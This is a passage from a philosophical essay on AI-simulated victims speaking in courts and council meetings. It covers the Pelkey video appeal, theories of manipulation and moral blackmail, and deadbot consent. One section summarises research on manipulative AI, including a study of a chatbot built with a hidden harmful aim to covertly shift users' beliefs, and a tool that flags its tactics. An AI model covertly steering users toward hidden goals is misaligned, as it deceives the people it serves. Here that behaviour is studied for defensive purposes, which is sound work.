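In separate briefs, the prosecution and Pelkey's relatives argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister and no different from others that courts allow, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The prosecution added that the siblings had been close and that the script matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out at the hearing.

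On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The three judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Arizona Supreme Court had found that those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial. "The AI video crossed that line," the judges wrote, because it didn't show anything that had happened. It presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it, which removed the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. They allowed the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

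The judges said they couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a part. The video opened with a disclosure, but they wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." This is a reason to doubt that a label solves the problem in the speed-limit example, because the monologue that the parents have approved and the campaign has labelled is much like the Pelkey video, with a demand added.

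Lang's remark about Pelkey's heart "as you saw it" suggests that he understood that Pelkey's sister had written the words. Lawyers usually assume that judges can resist being swayed by emotion. One expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that an experienced judge should be able to separate the emotion in such a video from its message, and that a jury would be "very different". If a judge who knew who had written the script could still call the forgiveness genuine, a labelled recording might affect a room of residents at least as much. However, the appeal judges inferred the video's effect on Lang only from what he said.

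Wales has defended it by asking whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful, but a film doesn't affect how long a man spends in prison. She also pointed out to Gault that American courts took about 15 years to accept photography. As of early October, the court had not set a date for the new sentencing, which Lang is due to conduct. Wales plans to read the same script aloud herself. The defence would then be answering a sister's opinion of her brother, which is easier to question than the same words delivered with her brother's face, though doing so would still be uncomfortable.

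The ruling is the first in Arizona on an AI depiction of a victim offered as impact evidence. Other judges have been wary of AI speakers for different reasons. According to The Daily Beast's *Dead Victim Brought Back by AI to Forgive His Killer in Court*, a New York appeals court had already stopped a man from using an AI avatar to argue his case.

Rule-makers have concentrated on other uses of AI. The Arizona Supreme Court had set up a committee on AI in the courts before the Pelkey hearing. One member, the law professor Gary Marchant, thought the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect in this case, but warned that later videos could be more dishonest and self-serving. In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. The rule would do little about a script like the one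 Pelkey's sister wrote, and the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing.

### From the courtroom to the council

Under the federal rules of evidence and similar state rules, a trial judge may exclude a relevant video before jurors see it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it might lead people to decide on an improper basis. The other side also has a right to reply, and a higher court can order a new hearing. At the council meeting, the chair can give the volunteer only one minute but cannot stop a recording for being too moving. In the United States, the First Amendment would prevent most attempts to create a power to do so. If the council adopts the proposed limit, nobody can appeal on the ground that the child's voice was unfair.

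Some of the courts' reasons for caution are also weaker in politics. The Booth majority thought a family's grief had little to do with how much punishment a killer deserved. But a speed limit is meant to prevent deaths, so a family's grief is relevant to whether the county should adopt one. The councillor is in a better position than Horcasitas in one way, because she has harmed nobody and can dispute the remedy without saying anything against the girl.

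The councillor is worse off in another way. Everyone in a courtroom knows that a defence lawyer's job is to argue for the defendant, so people can hear the lawyer's objections without assuming the lawyer despises the victim. Even with that protection, Booth's lawyers offered no rebuttal and Lamm did not challenge the video. The councillor would be speaking for herself, and would then have to ask the same people to re-elect her.

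## Is it manipulation or a legitimate appeal to emotion?

Defendants in ancient Athens used to bring their weeping children before the jury. Socrates refused to do this at his capital trial in 399 BC, where he was convicted. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jurors that he has three sons, one nearly grown and two still small, but won't bring any of them before the jury. He says begging would disgrace both him and the city. His better argument is that jurors have sworn to judge by the law, and a juror who acquits out of pity hands out justice as a favour.

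Like the majority's reasoning in Booth v. Maryland, his argument suits a trial better than a council meeting. Socrates' sons had no bearing on whether he had corrupted the young, whereas a child's death does bear on a speed limit.

### When feeling belongs in an argument

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* begins with a similar complaint, comparing a speaker who moves jurors to anger or pity with someone who bends a ruler before measuring with it. It then names pathos, the audience's state of feeling, as one of three means of persuasion, along with the speaker's character and the argument. One common reading reconciles the two passages by limiting the complaint to feelings that have nothing to do with the case. Aristotle defines pity as pain at a serious harm to someone who doesn't deserve it, of a kind that onlookers could fear for themselves or their families. So pity is mistaken if the harm is trivial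 or the sufferer deserved it. Aristotle also noticed that speakers arouse more pity when they use voice, dress and gesture to make the suffering seem close, and a dead girl's voice makes it seem very close.

Martha Nussbaum bases her theory of emotion on a similar idea. *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) argues that emotions are judgements of value about people and things that matter to our own lives and that we can't fully control. Compassion, for her, combines three judgements: that the suffering is serious, that the sufferer isn't to blame for it, and that the sufferer's good is part of what one cares about. A councillor who heard the facts about the nine-year-old and felt nothing would have missed something true. But none of these judgements is about what would have saved the girl, so the councillor can't use compassion to choose between a lower limit and lights at the junctions.

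Logic textbooks long listed the appeal to pity as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, an argumentation theorist, replied in *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), and later in a book about pity alone, that whether it is a fallacy depends on the purpose of the discussion. Need is a good reason to give to a charity, so a charity may appeal to pity. A student's hard year may be a good reason for a later deadline, but it's no evidence that the student's exam answers were right. (Under a similar test in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an emotional appeal must be accurate and relevant.) Walton added that even a relevant appeal goes wrong if the speaker uses it to shut off questions the discussion needs.

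One of Walton's case studies shows how that can happen. In October 1990, when the United States was considering war with Iraq, a fifteen-year-old Kuwaiti who gave only her first name, Nayirah, tearfully told a group of members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. Her listeners didn't know that her father was Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, or that a public relations firm had helped prepare her. Human rights investigators later found no reliable evidence for the story. Pity was an appropriate response, since atrocities are relevant to a decision about war, but it would have been hard to ask a crying girl who her father was.

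Iris Marion Young, a political theorist, worried more about the people whom calm debate leaves out. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that a preference for orderly, dispassionate argument favours the educated, and that people can attend a meeting but have no influence because others don't take their way of speaking seriously. Testimony can also reveal a wrong that has no name yet. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women told one another, and then the public, what men had done to them at work. On Young's view, the girl's mother should speak, and the council shouldn't hold her tears against her. But a councillor who can't mention the junctions is also present but unable to take part in the debate.

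All four writers leave room for strong feeling about the girl's death. They give much less support to the request to make opponents look heartless, which is a judgement about everyone who votes no, not about the death. In this councillor's case, that judgement is false.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including making someone feel guilty for preferring the other option and convincing them that choosing that option will bring scorn from friends. The speed-limit monologue does something like both.

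The fairest test is version (a), in which the parents have agreed, every fact about the crash is true, and the words are labeled as a simulation.

| Theory | An influence is manipulative if... | Is the labelled monologue manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it | No |
| Bypassing reason | it produces a choice without any input from the target's deliberation | No |
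| Undermining the response to reasons | it deliberately makes the target respond badly to reasons | Probably |
| Faulty mental states | the influencer tries to cause beliefs, desires or emotions that the influencer considers faulty | It depends on what the volunteer thinks of opponents |
| Carelessness | the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the target | The accusation is, the facts aren't |
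| Pressure | it makes refusal costly but not unthinkable | Yes |
| Disrespectful trickery | it tricks people and doesn't respect their capacity to reflect | Unclear |

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold the first view. They wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", and technology researchers have often followed them. Very little about the monologue is hidden, because everyone in the room knows who is playing it and what the campaign wants. They also argue that a blatant guilt trip isn't a counterexample, because either you can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or you can, and you have simply acted on a bad reason. The silent councillor fits neither description, since she could have spoken, and wanting to keep her seat isn't obviously a bad reason for a politician to stay quiet. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes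 overt. Ordinary usage supports this, since people call nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though both are hard to miss.

For some philosophers, manipulation requires only that the purpose be hidden. Gregory Whitfield says that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and make those intentions deniable. If anyone complained about the monologue, the campaign could say that it only wanted the council to hear the girl, although the volunteer told the assistant that the aim was to make opponents look heartless. The label covers the source of the words but not their purpose. A label that covered both would probably ruin the effect, which suggests that the monologue does depend on some concealment. But the concealment works only on people who take the monologue for a tribute, and the councillor probably doesn't.

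The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to pin down. Taken literally, it covers a hypothetical subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink, but not a monologue that asks a room to think about a crash. If it means any influence that isn't an argument, it covers that monologue, but also graphic smoking warnings and even the question "How would you feel if someone did that to you?"

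Massimo Renzo's 2025 version avoids both extremes. On this view, manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons but deliberately make them do it badly, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Even if the lower limit is an excellent idea, the campaign would be manipulating a councillor if it deliberately got her to vote for it because she dreads looking heartless. The difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all such theories, is deciding which reasons count. For example, the councillor's fear of losing her seat is a reason for her to vote for the limit, even if it isn't a reason for the county to adopt it.

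*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to move one of their levers away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting. Noggle wanted a parallel with lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. Similarly, a speaker who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give the children's suffering its proper weight isn't manipulating anyone.

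By this standard most of the monologue is innocent, since the volunteer surely thinks that the council ought to grieve for the girl. But emotions can also mislead by making one fact seem too important. Noggle's example is a man who, while he and his anxious partner are deciding whose family to visit, reminds her that she might lose her job. The girl's death is relevant to the speed limit in a way that the job isn't relevant to the visit. Still, if other people died at the unlit junctions, a minute of the girl's voice could make the council forget them, and a volunteer who wanted that would be manipulating the council.

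The accusation is harder to judge. If the volunteer believes that anyone who opposes the limit must be heartless, the accusation is unfair but not manipulative. If the volunteer knows that some opponents have decent reasons and wants them to look heartless anyway, it is manipulative. Nobody can tell which from the script alone. Noggle accepted that outsiders can rarely be sure, and concluded that a rule against manipulation is more useful for examining one's own motives than for blaming strangers.

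In Klenk's theory, manipulators are careless, meaning they choose a method without caring whether it shows anyone a reason to go along. They don't have to intend to lead people astray. A volunteer who includes the driver's speed to help the council understand the crash isn't careless. The accusation, which the volunteer requested for its effect, gives nobody a reason to lower the limit. The theory also suits machines, because software that keeps whichever message wins the most votes can be careless in this sense without intending anything.

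The councillor's case most clearly counts as manipulation under theories that treat manipulation as a form of pressure. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but refusing would be awkward, and they counted such cases as manipulation. The councillor is in much the same position, with a larger audience. However, this theory also counts some legitimate pressure as manipulation. A voter who tells the councillor "Back the limit or I'll vote for someone else" is applying pressure too, and democracy depends on voters being able to do that. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account avoids this problem by treating pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness. But it would be odd to call the councillor's reluctance to hurt a bereaved family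 a weakness.

Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) roughly defines manipulation as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice. The labelled monologue contains little trickery, but the accusation doesn't help anyone reflect, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on which half of the definition matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, and wants one good enough to support a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, though such a right would be awkward to enforce against speeches to a council.

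Calling the monologue manipulation wouldn't settle whether it is wrong, because few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, manipulation usually needs a justification, such as lives at stake and no better way to save them. Road-safety campaigners can claim that lives are at stake, but they will find it harder to claim that there is no better way, because they could play the same recording without the accusation.

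### Two different wrongs

Anne Barnhill has suggested that, in many practical cases, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that people object to. The monologue has two such features, since it may distort what listeners think and it makes replying in public socially harder.

Another example of Rudinow's shows the difference. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist can tell he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. The man has changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation. At the council meeting, a resident who leaves convinced that only heartless people oppose the limit is like the officer, while a councillor who knows better and says nothing is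 like the psychiatrist.

Either wrong can occur without the other. Someone who hears the monologue alone at home may come to overrate what a lower limit would achieve, but nobody is there to punish them for objecting. A dry report of the crash could end by inviting each councillor to explain a "no" vote to the girl's mother. That report would distort very little, but few councillors would want to give her that explanation.

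Most of the theories fit distorted judgement better. Claudia Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for tampering with a person's thinking rather than their circumstances. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, which he called heresthetic and explained as "structuring the world so you can win". Other philosophers use "manipulation" for tampering with either thinking or circumstances. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that manipulation need not take away any of a person's autonomy, and the councillor would be a good example, because she knows exactly what the campaign is doing to her and why she is keeping quiet.

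Making it socially harder to reply also harms listeners, whom theories about manipulators and their targets tend to overlook. A resident who would have liked to hear about the junctions never does. Nobody has interfered with her reasoning, and she may reason very well from the speeches she heard, but she has to do so without the one that was never given.

### Coercion, moral blackmail and social pressure

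Perhaps making it socially harder to reply is a mild form of coercion. Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives, and on one test it requires incentives too strong to reasonably expect a rational person to resist. The monologue rarely goes that far. In the example with a hundred residents, ten opponents spoke even after hearing it, and a councillor who joins them may lose votes but not her house. The campaign also makes no threat to act against her itself, relying instead on the audience to punish her.

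A closer match is moral blackmail, which Keller (2016), in *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, describes as arranging a person's circumstances so that it would be morally wrong to do anything except what the blackmailer wants. In one of Keller's cases, as Lai (2024) retells it in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, you refuse to look after my dog, so I leave it on your doorstep and go on holiday, knowing that you think it wrong to let a dog die. The method works only on decent people, since someone willing to let the dog starve could ignore it. Keller argues that families use it to make women and girls do most of the caring, and that governments use it to pass duties of care on to families. In *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, Keller extends the worry to professionals who have a duty to look after someone else's interests.

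If voting against the limit was permissible before the recording, it still is afterwards, and the campaign has only made it look wrong. But the monologue can come close to making it wrong to reply, because wanting to spare the girl's parents is a moral reason to keep quiet. That reason probably isn't decisive, because a councillor owes the county her honest opinion and can give it gently, so the monologue falls short of Keller's definition.

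Lai asks when protesters may put others in such a position, and compares activists who lock themselves to a coal railway with activists who chain themselves together inside an abortion clinic. In both cases, nobody can carry on without risking injury to the activists. For illustration, Lai assumes that the first cause is just and the second unjust, and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own cases. On Lai's account, a protest is blackmail if it makes an otherwise permissible act wrong, but not if the targets already had decisive reason to do what the protesters want, because then it only adds another reason. To be permissible, the protest must also endanger only the protesters, and its goal must be important enough to justify the disruption.

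This test gives different results for the vote and the reply. If the councillors already ought to lower the limit, pressing them to vote for it gives them another reason to do their duty. The campaign will certainly think they ought to, although the meeting is supposed to settle that question. But nobody in the room had a duty to keep quiet about the junctions. A good cause might therefore excuse pressure to vote for the lower limit, but not pressure to keep quiet.

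John Stuart Mill thought that pressure on opinions was dangerous even when no law backed it. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that social intolerance "kills no one, roots out no opinions", but leads people to disguise what they think. He believed this harms everyone who might have learned from hearing those opinions. Mill didn't want the law to police the tone of debate, but he thought the worst offence of tone was to "stigmatize those who hold the contrary opinion as bad and immoral men", which is close to what the volunteer asked for.

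One objection is that politicians ought to fear looking indifferent to dead children. That is true of politicians who are indifferent. Elsewhere in the book, Mill discusses people whose faults harm mainly themselves, and he distinguishes the penalties that follow naturally from other people's low opinion of them from the penalties that others inflict to punish them. Similarly, a councillor who opposes the limit in front of the girl's parents will lose some goodwill whatever the campaign does. She can't fairly object to that loss, but she can object to the extra penalty the campaign designed, because it falls on everyone who votes no, including people who care about the girl and prefer the lights. "A deliberate social penalty on an opinion" describes this wrong better than "coercion" or "blackmail" does.

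### How AI researchers use these theories

AI researchers have borrowed much of this philosophy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair people's decision-making. The team, most of whom worked at Google, argued that companies had concentrated on harmful outcomes, such as self-harm, and should pay more attention to harm in the process of persuasion. On this view, manipulating someone does some harm even if it leads to a good decision.

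Their list of manipulative strategies includes gaslighting, scapegoating and threats, and two other entries fit the monologue. One is stimulating negative emotions, under which they discuss appeals to guilt. The other is social conformity pressure, such as suggesting that a person's social circle might disapprove of their choice. They place manipulative strategies and deception in the group with the highest risk of harm.

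The theory behind the list isn't quite consistent. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as covert, but threats and warnings of disapproval are made openly, and their own definition omits covertness. The definition also concerns what a system communicates to its users, and in the speed-limit example the user is the volunteer, whom nobody is manipulating. El-Sayed and colleagues do mean to cover such cases, because they include campaign text that a person can use word for word. They exclude general information about how to persuade or manipulate, so they would not cover a volunteer who only asked how such monologues work.

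A list of cues also can't distinguish guilt people should feel from guilt they shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about preferring something seriously immoral may not be manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can inform good reasoning, but the cue "stimulation of negative emotions" would cover an honest description of almost any fatal crash. A message that matches a cue therefore deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily manipulative. Nor is it necessarily persuasive, since appeals to guilt were associated with less persuasion in Google DeepMind's later experiments.

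Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, chose the hidden-influence view instead, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective the system hides from them. They built an interface that flags a chatbot's tactics as emotional, cognitive or social pressure and explains how each may be affecting the user. In an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw the explanations shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78 per cent less than those who didn't. In a small pilot, an earlier version of the chatbot was so blatant that people often noticed the manipulation unaided and took less interest in the explanations, so the team made it subtler.

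Explanations like these are a remedy for distorted judgement. A resident who read that the monologue uses social pressure might think more clearly about the limit. The councillor already knows that it does, and this doesn't make it easier for her to speak.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use of AI. It concludes that in experiments, AI-written material can change beliefs about as well as human writing, but that documented use of AI for manipulation isn't yet widespread.

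### A word for the other side's emotions?

People who have seen how the word "manipulative" is used in politics may find this too neat. People tend to be moved by a victim who speaks for their own side but think a victim who speaks for the other side is being used. Someone who admired the Parkland calls may well have winced at Charlie Kirk's simulated message to churchgoers, and vice versa.

The writer Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described many sales and advertising practices as manipulative. Skwire thought they suspected manipulation because they considered consumers' choices irrational, and she called this contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her point as a fair warning, whether or not she was right about the economists. A councillor who loses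 the vote could make the same mistake about residents who listened to the facts and want slower traffic.

Calling an emotional appeal manipulation can also favour people who already have power. Patricia Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who can't get what they want openly. Manuel and Patricia Oliver used their son's voice after years of argument that they thought had achieved nothing. A rule against emotional pressure would hinder a bereaved family more than a trade association with lobbyists.

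These are good reasons to distrust the word "manipulation", but they don't show that it is meaningless. One check is to use the same script for the opposing cause. Suppose opponents of the limit play the voice of a man who died because an ambulance took too long on slower roads, and add the same line about heartless people. The line makes it risky to reply to either recording, so anyone who objects to only one is judging the speed limit.

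Noggle's theory also offers campaigns some protection, because it defines manipulation by what the influencer believes. An opponent can't establish that a campaign is manipulative just by judging the emotions it appeals to misplaced. But under this theory a sincere fanatic never counts as a manipulator, however unfair the message is.

We can often do without the word "manipulation". Allen Wood argues that moral debate goes better when people use such terms to point to facts about a situation instead of to express disapproval. Calling the speech manipulative starts an argument about whose feelings are sincere. If the objection is instead that the volunteer tells the council that anyone who votes no doesn't care about the girl, both sides can check the script, and the volunteer could cut that line without removing anything about the girl's death.

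## What changes when the victim who speaks is simulated?

Suppose a passenger who survived the crash speaks at the council meeting. She can say whether the driver braked, because she was in the car. If the councillor asks her about the unlit junctions, she can answer or admit that she has never thought about them, and by the end of the evening she may have decided that she would rather have the lights. If she made up the part about the brakes and somebody finds out, people will hold it against her.

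A recording in the dead girl's voice can't do any of this, although it may still say a good deal that is true.

### What the girl could have told them

A council could learn the driver's speed from a simulated victim's monologue if the scriptwriter took it from the police report. Philosophers disagree about how we gain knowledge from other people's word, and one theory, the transmission view, would seem to rule out learning anything from a simulated victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that, on this view, a listener can gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker already has it. But the view has trouble with Stella, an imaginary creationist who teaches evolution accurately from textbooks. Her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved from an earlier species, even though she doesn't believe it.

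The police report doesn't record what the girl felt. If the recording has her say that she saw the car and thought it would stop, somebody invented that line. The encyclopedia discusses Sanford Goldberg's case of Fred, who is normally honest but makes up a story about where Barney spent the day, and the story happens to be true. Wilma believes Fred and is right, but only by luck, so it seems wrong to say that she knows. The girl may well have been frightened, but the councillors could have worked that out themselves, and the recording gives them no new evidence of it.

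A real witness also knows things that don't suit the campaign. The passenger may mention that the driver was already going slower than the proposed limit. A campaign is unlikely to include that in a script for a simulated passenger.

### Who answers for the words?

In another theory of testimony, the assurance view, telling somebody something is like giving them your word. A friend who tells you the ice cream shop is open guarantees it, and the guarantee is part of your reason to believe it. The usual objection is that a stranger who overhears the conversation has received no guarantee but seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. So taking responsibility may not be what makes a statement believable. It matters more when the shop turns out to be shut and somebody has to explain the mistake.

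*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) applies this concern to machines. It argues that making a claim is an act for which others can hold you responsible, so a machine can't really make claims, because nobody can hold it responsible. The paper compares AI output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things. The squawk may be a reliable sign, like a sensor's reading, but the parrot isn't vouching for anything. On this account, AI output gives people a reason to believe or do something only if a person accepts responsibility for it. Readers who think machines might one day be responsible for what they say can still accept the point here, because the audience hears the words as the girl's, and she can't answer for them.

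Someone else has to answer for what the simulated girl says, and it may not be clear who. If the councillor asks how anyone knows that the girl would have blamed the council, the volunteer may say that the assistant wrote that line, and the parents may say that they only checked the facts. Sparrow and Flenady point out that "the machine said so" excuses the person who relied on the machine but doesn't justify the claim. They also warn against holding people to claims they never made, which could easily happen to grieving parents who skimmed a draft.

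Like a simulated victim, a witness who wrote a letter and then died can't take questions, but she knew what had happened and chose her own words. Making the girl interactive, like the avatar of Joaquin Oliver that Jim Acosta interviewed, wouldn't help much. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026), in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, imagine a woman called Anne Clark who spends her last years recording journals and interviews for a digital version of herself. They argue that even with all that material, Anne's values would allow more than one reasonable answer to some questions. Anne would have decided which answer to give, but the software can only pick one she might have given, and after many such picks it may no longer resemble her.

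The choice between lowering the speed limit and lighting the junctions is that sort of question, and a nine-year-old leaves behind much less material for a simulation than Anne did. If the girl's avatar switched to favouring the lights in response to the councillor's case, the council would learn something about the software rather than about what she would have thought.

### The volunteer's words in the girl's voice

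If the volunteer says that anyone who votes no doesn't care about dead children, the councillor can answer that this is unfair, and most of the room will treat it as an ordinary exchange. When the same sentence comes in the girl's voice, answering it means contradicting a victim, which people are reluctant to do, even though the volunteer still chooses the words. A living victim who reads out a campaign's script also makes it harder to rebut, but she can refuse to read a line.

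The girl may also end up speaking for many other people. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, calls someone an informal political representative if they speak or act for a group without being elected or formally selected. Her examples range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour at a city council meeting. People can become representatives simply because an audience treats them as such, so the council could make the girl a representative of every child in the county. A dead child can't deny that she has this role, as living people sometimes do. Townsend and Lupin discuss people who are taken for spokespersons even though they keep denying it.

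*The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Linda Alcoff, 1994) asks when anyone has the right to represent somebody else. One case is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed. They objected that the public would listen to her instead of to them, though they did not question her intentions. A simulated child could have the same effect at the council meeting if the recording uses the minute when a bereaved parent would have spoken.

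In another of Alcoff's cases, the first President Bush announced in 1989 that the Panamanian people wanted Manuel Noriega out, and then planned an invasion. Many Panamanians may have wanted Noriega gone without wanting American troops to remove him. Similarly, the girl would certainly have preferred to live, but that doesn't mean she would have supported a particular speed limit.

Alcoff accepts that people sometimes speak for others, because refusing to could mean abandoning those who are less able to be heard. She wouldn't want to stop Rigoberta Menchú, for instance, from speaking for Guatemalan Indians. She also thinks that speaking about people is sometimes hard to separate from speaking for them, so even the third-person version of the monologue represents the girl in some way. But she insists that speakers take responsibility for what they say, and warns that writers who avoid "I" by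 using the passive voice make that responsibility disappear. The volunteer does something similar by replacing their own "I" with the girl's.

### The case for letting the dead speak

There is also a good case for letting a simulated victim speak. Parents have always spoken for their dead children, and nobody calls them impostors. Novelists and actors give victims invented words. If the campaign labels the recording clearly, nobody is fooled. And parents who listened to a child for nine years may know fairly well what she would say. Manuel Oliver describes his son's avatar as "just another advocacy tool" in Michigan Public's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive*, and it is fair to ask why a voice should be worse than a photograph on a placard.

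The technique is older than computers. In a Roman court in 56 BC, Cicero spoke as Appius Claudius, the long-dead ancestor of a hostile witness, and scolded her for her behaviour.

The comparison with families works best when a mother says, "She would have wanted this." A councillor can gently ask why she thinks so, and the mother may reply that the girl was always scared of that road. When the recording changes "she would have wanted" to "I want", the mother's opinion sounds like the girl's own statement. The Arizona appeal judges objected to the same change in the Pelkey video. Cicero's performance was closer to the mother's speech than to the recording, since everyone in court could see that he was the one speaking.

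Novels are a harder test, because some have changed politics. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to turn readers against slavery, and she invented its victims. But she published it under her own name, so critics could argue with her without insulting a real dead person. Defenders of slavery answered with novels of their own, and when critics accused her of making up the cruelty, she published a second book that set out her evidence. A named author who is prepared to produce the evidence removes a good part of the objection to the labelled composite child.

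People who see an "AI-generated" label won't think that the girl recorded the speech, but they still won't know whether her parents, the campaign or an assistant chose the words. They would learn more from "The campaign wrote this and her parents approved it", which isn't much longer.

How much parents know about their child's views depends on the child and the question. Joaquin Oliver was seventeen and had written about his political views. A nine-year-old's parents may know that she hated crossing the road outside her school, but they can hardly know whether she would have chosen a lower speed limit or better lighting. Parents can tell the council what they know themselves. Some couldn't bear to, and a recording would let them take part without standing up in front of a crowd. So would a letter written in their own name and read out by a friend.

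### Who can agree for a dead child?

The families behind the Shotline calls had all consented, but Irene Solaiman still saw a difficulty. "There's no real delineation of who those loved ones are," she said in Michigan Public's report on the calls, and she asked whether control might instead lie with the developer or whoever distributes the voice. Suppose the girl's parents are divorced. Her mother supports the lower limit, while her father, a paramedic, thinks it would slow ambulances. Each could commission a recording, and the council could hear the dead girl's simulated voice argue for and against the limit on the same evening.

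*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three parties: the person whose data is used, whoever holds that data after the death, and the people meant to interact with the simulation. In one of its invented stories, Bianca uses a free app to talk to a simulation of her grandmother Laura. While she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the simulation advises her to order it from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura's memory, and finds that the app has no way to dispose of the simulation. A simulation used in a campaign can also say things the family wouldn't want. Parents who agree to let a simulation of their daughter ask drivers to slow down haven't agreed to let it call the neighbours heartless.

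Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who work on the ethics of the digital afterlife, say people should treat the data of the dead somewhat as museums should treat human remains, and never use it solely as a means to an end such as profit. They proposed a ban on services that recreate users' relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska agree that companies should seek the consent of the people they simulate, but they don't think a ban is feasible, partly because a company would struggle to verify that consent. An AI assistant would have the same trouble verifying a volunteer's claim that the parents have agreed. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that services ask users, for example, whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person wanted to be remembered. This is a good question about a grandmother, but few parents will have discussed it with a nine-year-old.

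They also recommend getting consent from the people who are meant to interact with the simulation. In another of their stories, a dying man secretly makes a simulation of himself for his adult children, and when his son ignores it, the service keeps sending him messages. A council can't ask everyone in the hall for consent before each speaker without making public debate impossible. But the girl's brother might be in the hall, and somebody should at least warn him before he hears her voice.

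Kozlovski and colleagues report that some scholars would replace ownership of a dead person's likeness with stewardship, which involves duties of care and a date on which permission ends. An end date would suit campaigns well, because parents who agreed in March to a recording about the speed limit may not want it used to promote a road tax in October. It is unsettled who should be the steward. Families, estates and archives all have some claim and may want different things.

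### The versions side by side

The comparison below covers the versions in which a victim speaks.

| Version | Consent | Truth | Label | Chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Real child, parents agree | From the parents; the child's view is unknown | The facts can be true, but the words aren't hers | Yes | Poor, because objectors seem to contradict both the girl and her parents |
| (b) Real child, nobody asked | None | As in (a), with no parent to correct mistakes | Not specified | Poor, unless the family protests |
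| (c) Composite child | No single person to ask | Depends on how the writer combines the cases | Yes | Somewhat better, since no real child is speaking |
| (d) Invented child presented as real | Nobody to ask | False | None | Worst, because objectors must doubt a death |
| (e) Living survivor, edited | From the survivor | Her own account, if the edits keep her meaning | Not needed for light edits | Better, because she can listen and answer |

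Getting the parents' consent is plainly better than not asking them, but it probably makes the recording harder to answer.

The composite can mislead even if every detail comes from a real case. Suppose a driver doing fifty killed one child on a dark main road, and a driver doing twenty killed another outside a school. A scriptwriter could combine the speed from the first crash with the school from the second. The lower limit might well have prevented the invented crash, but neither of the real ones.

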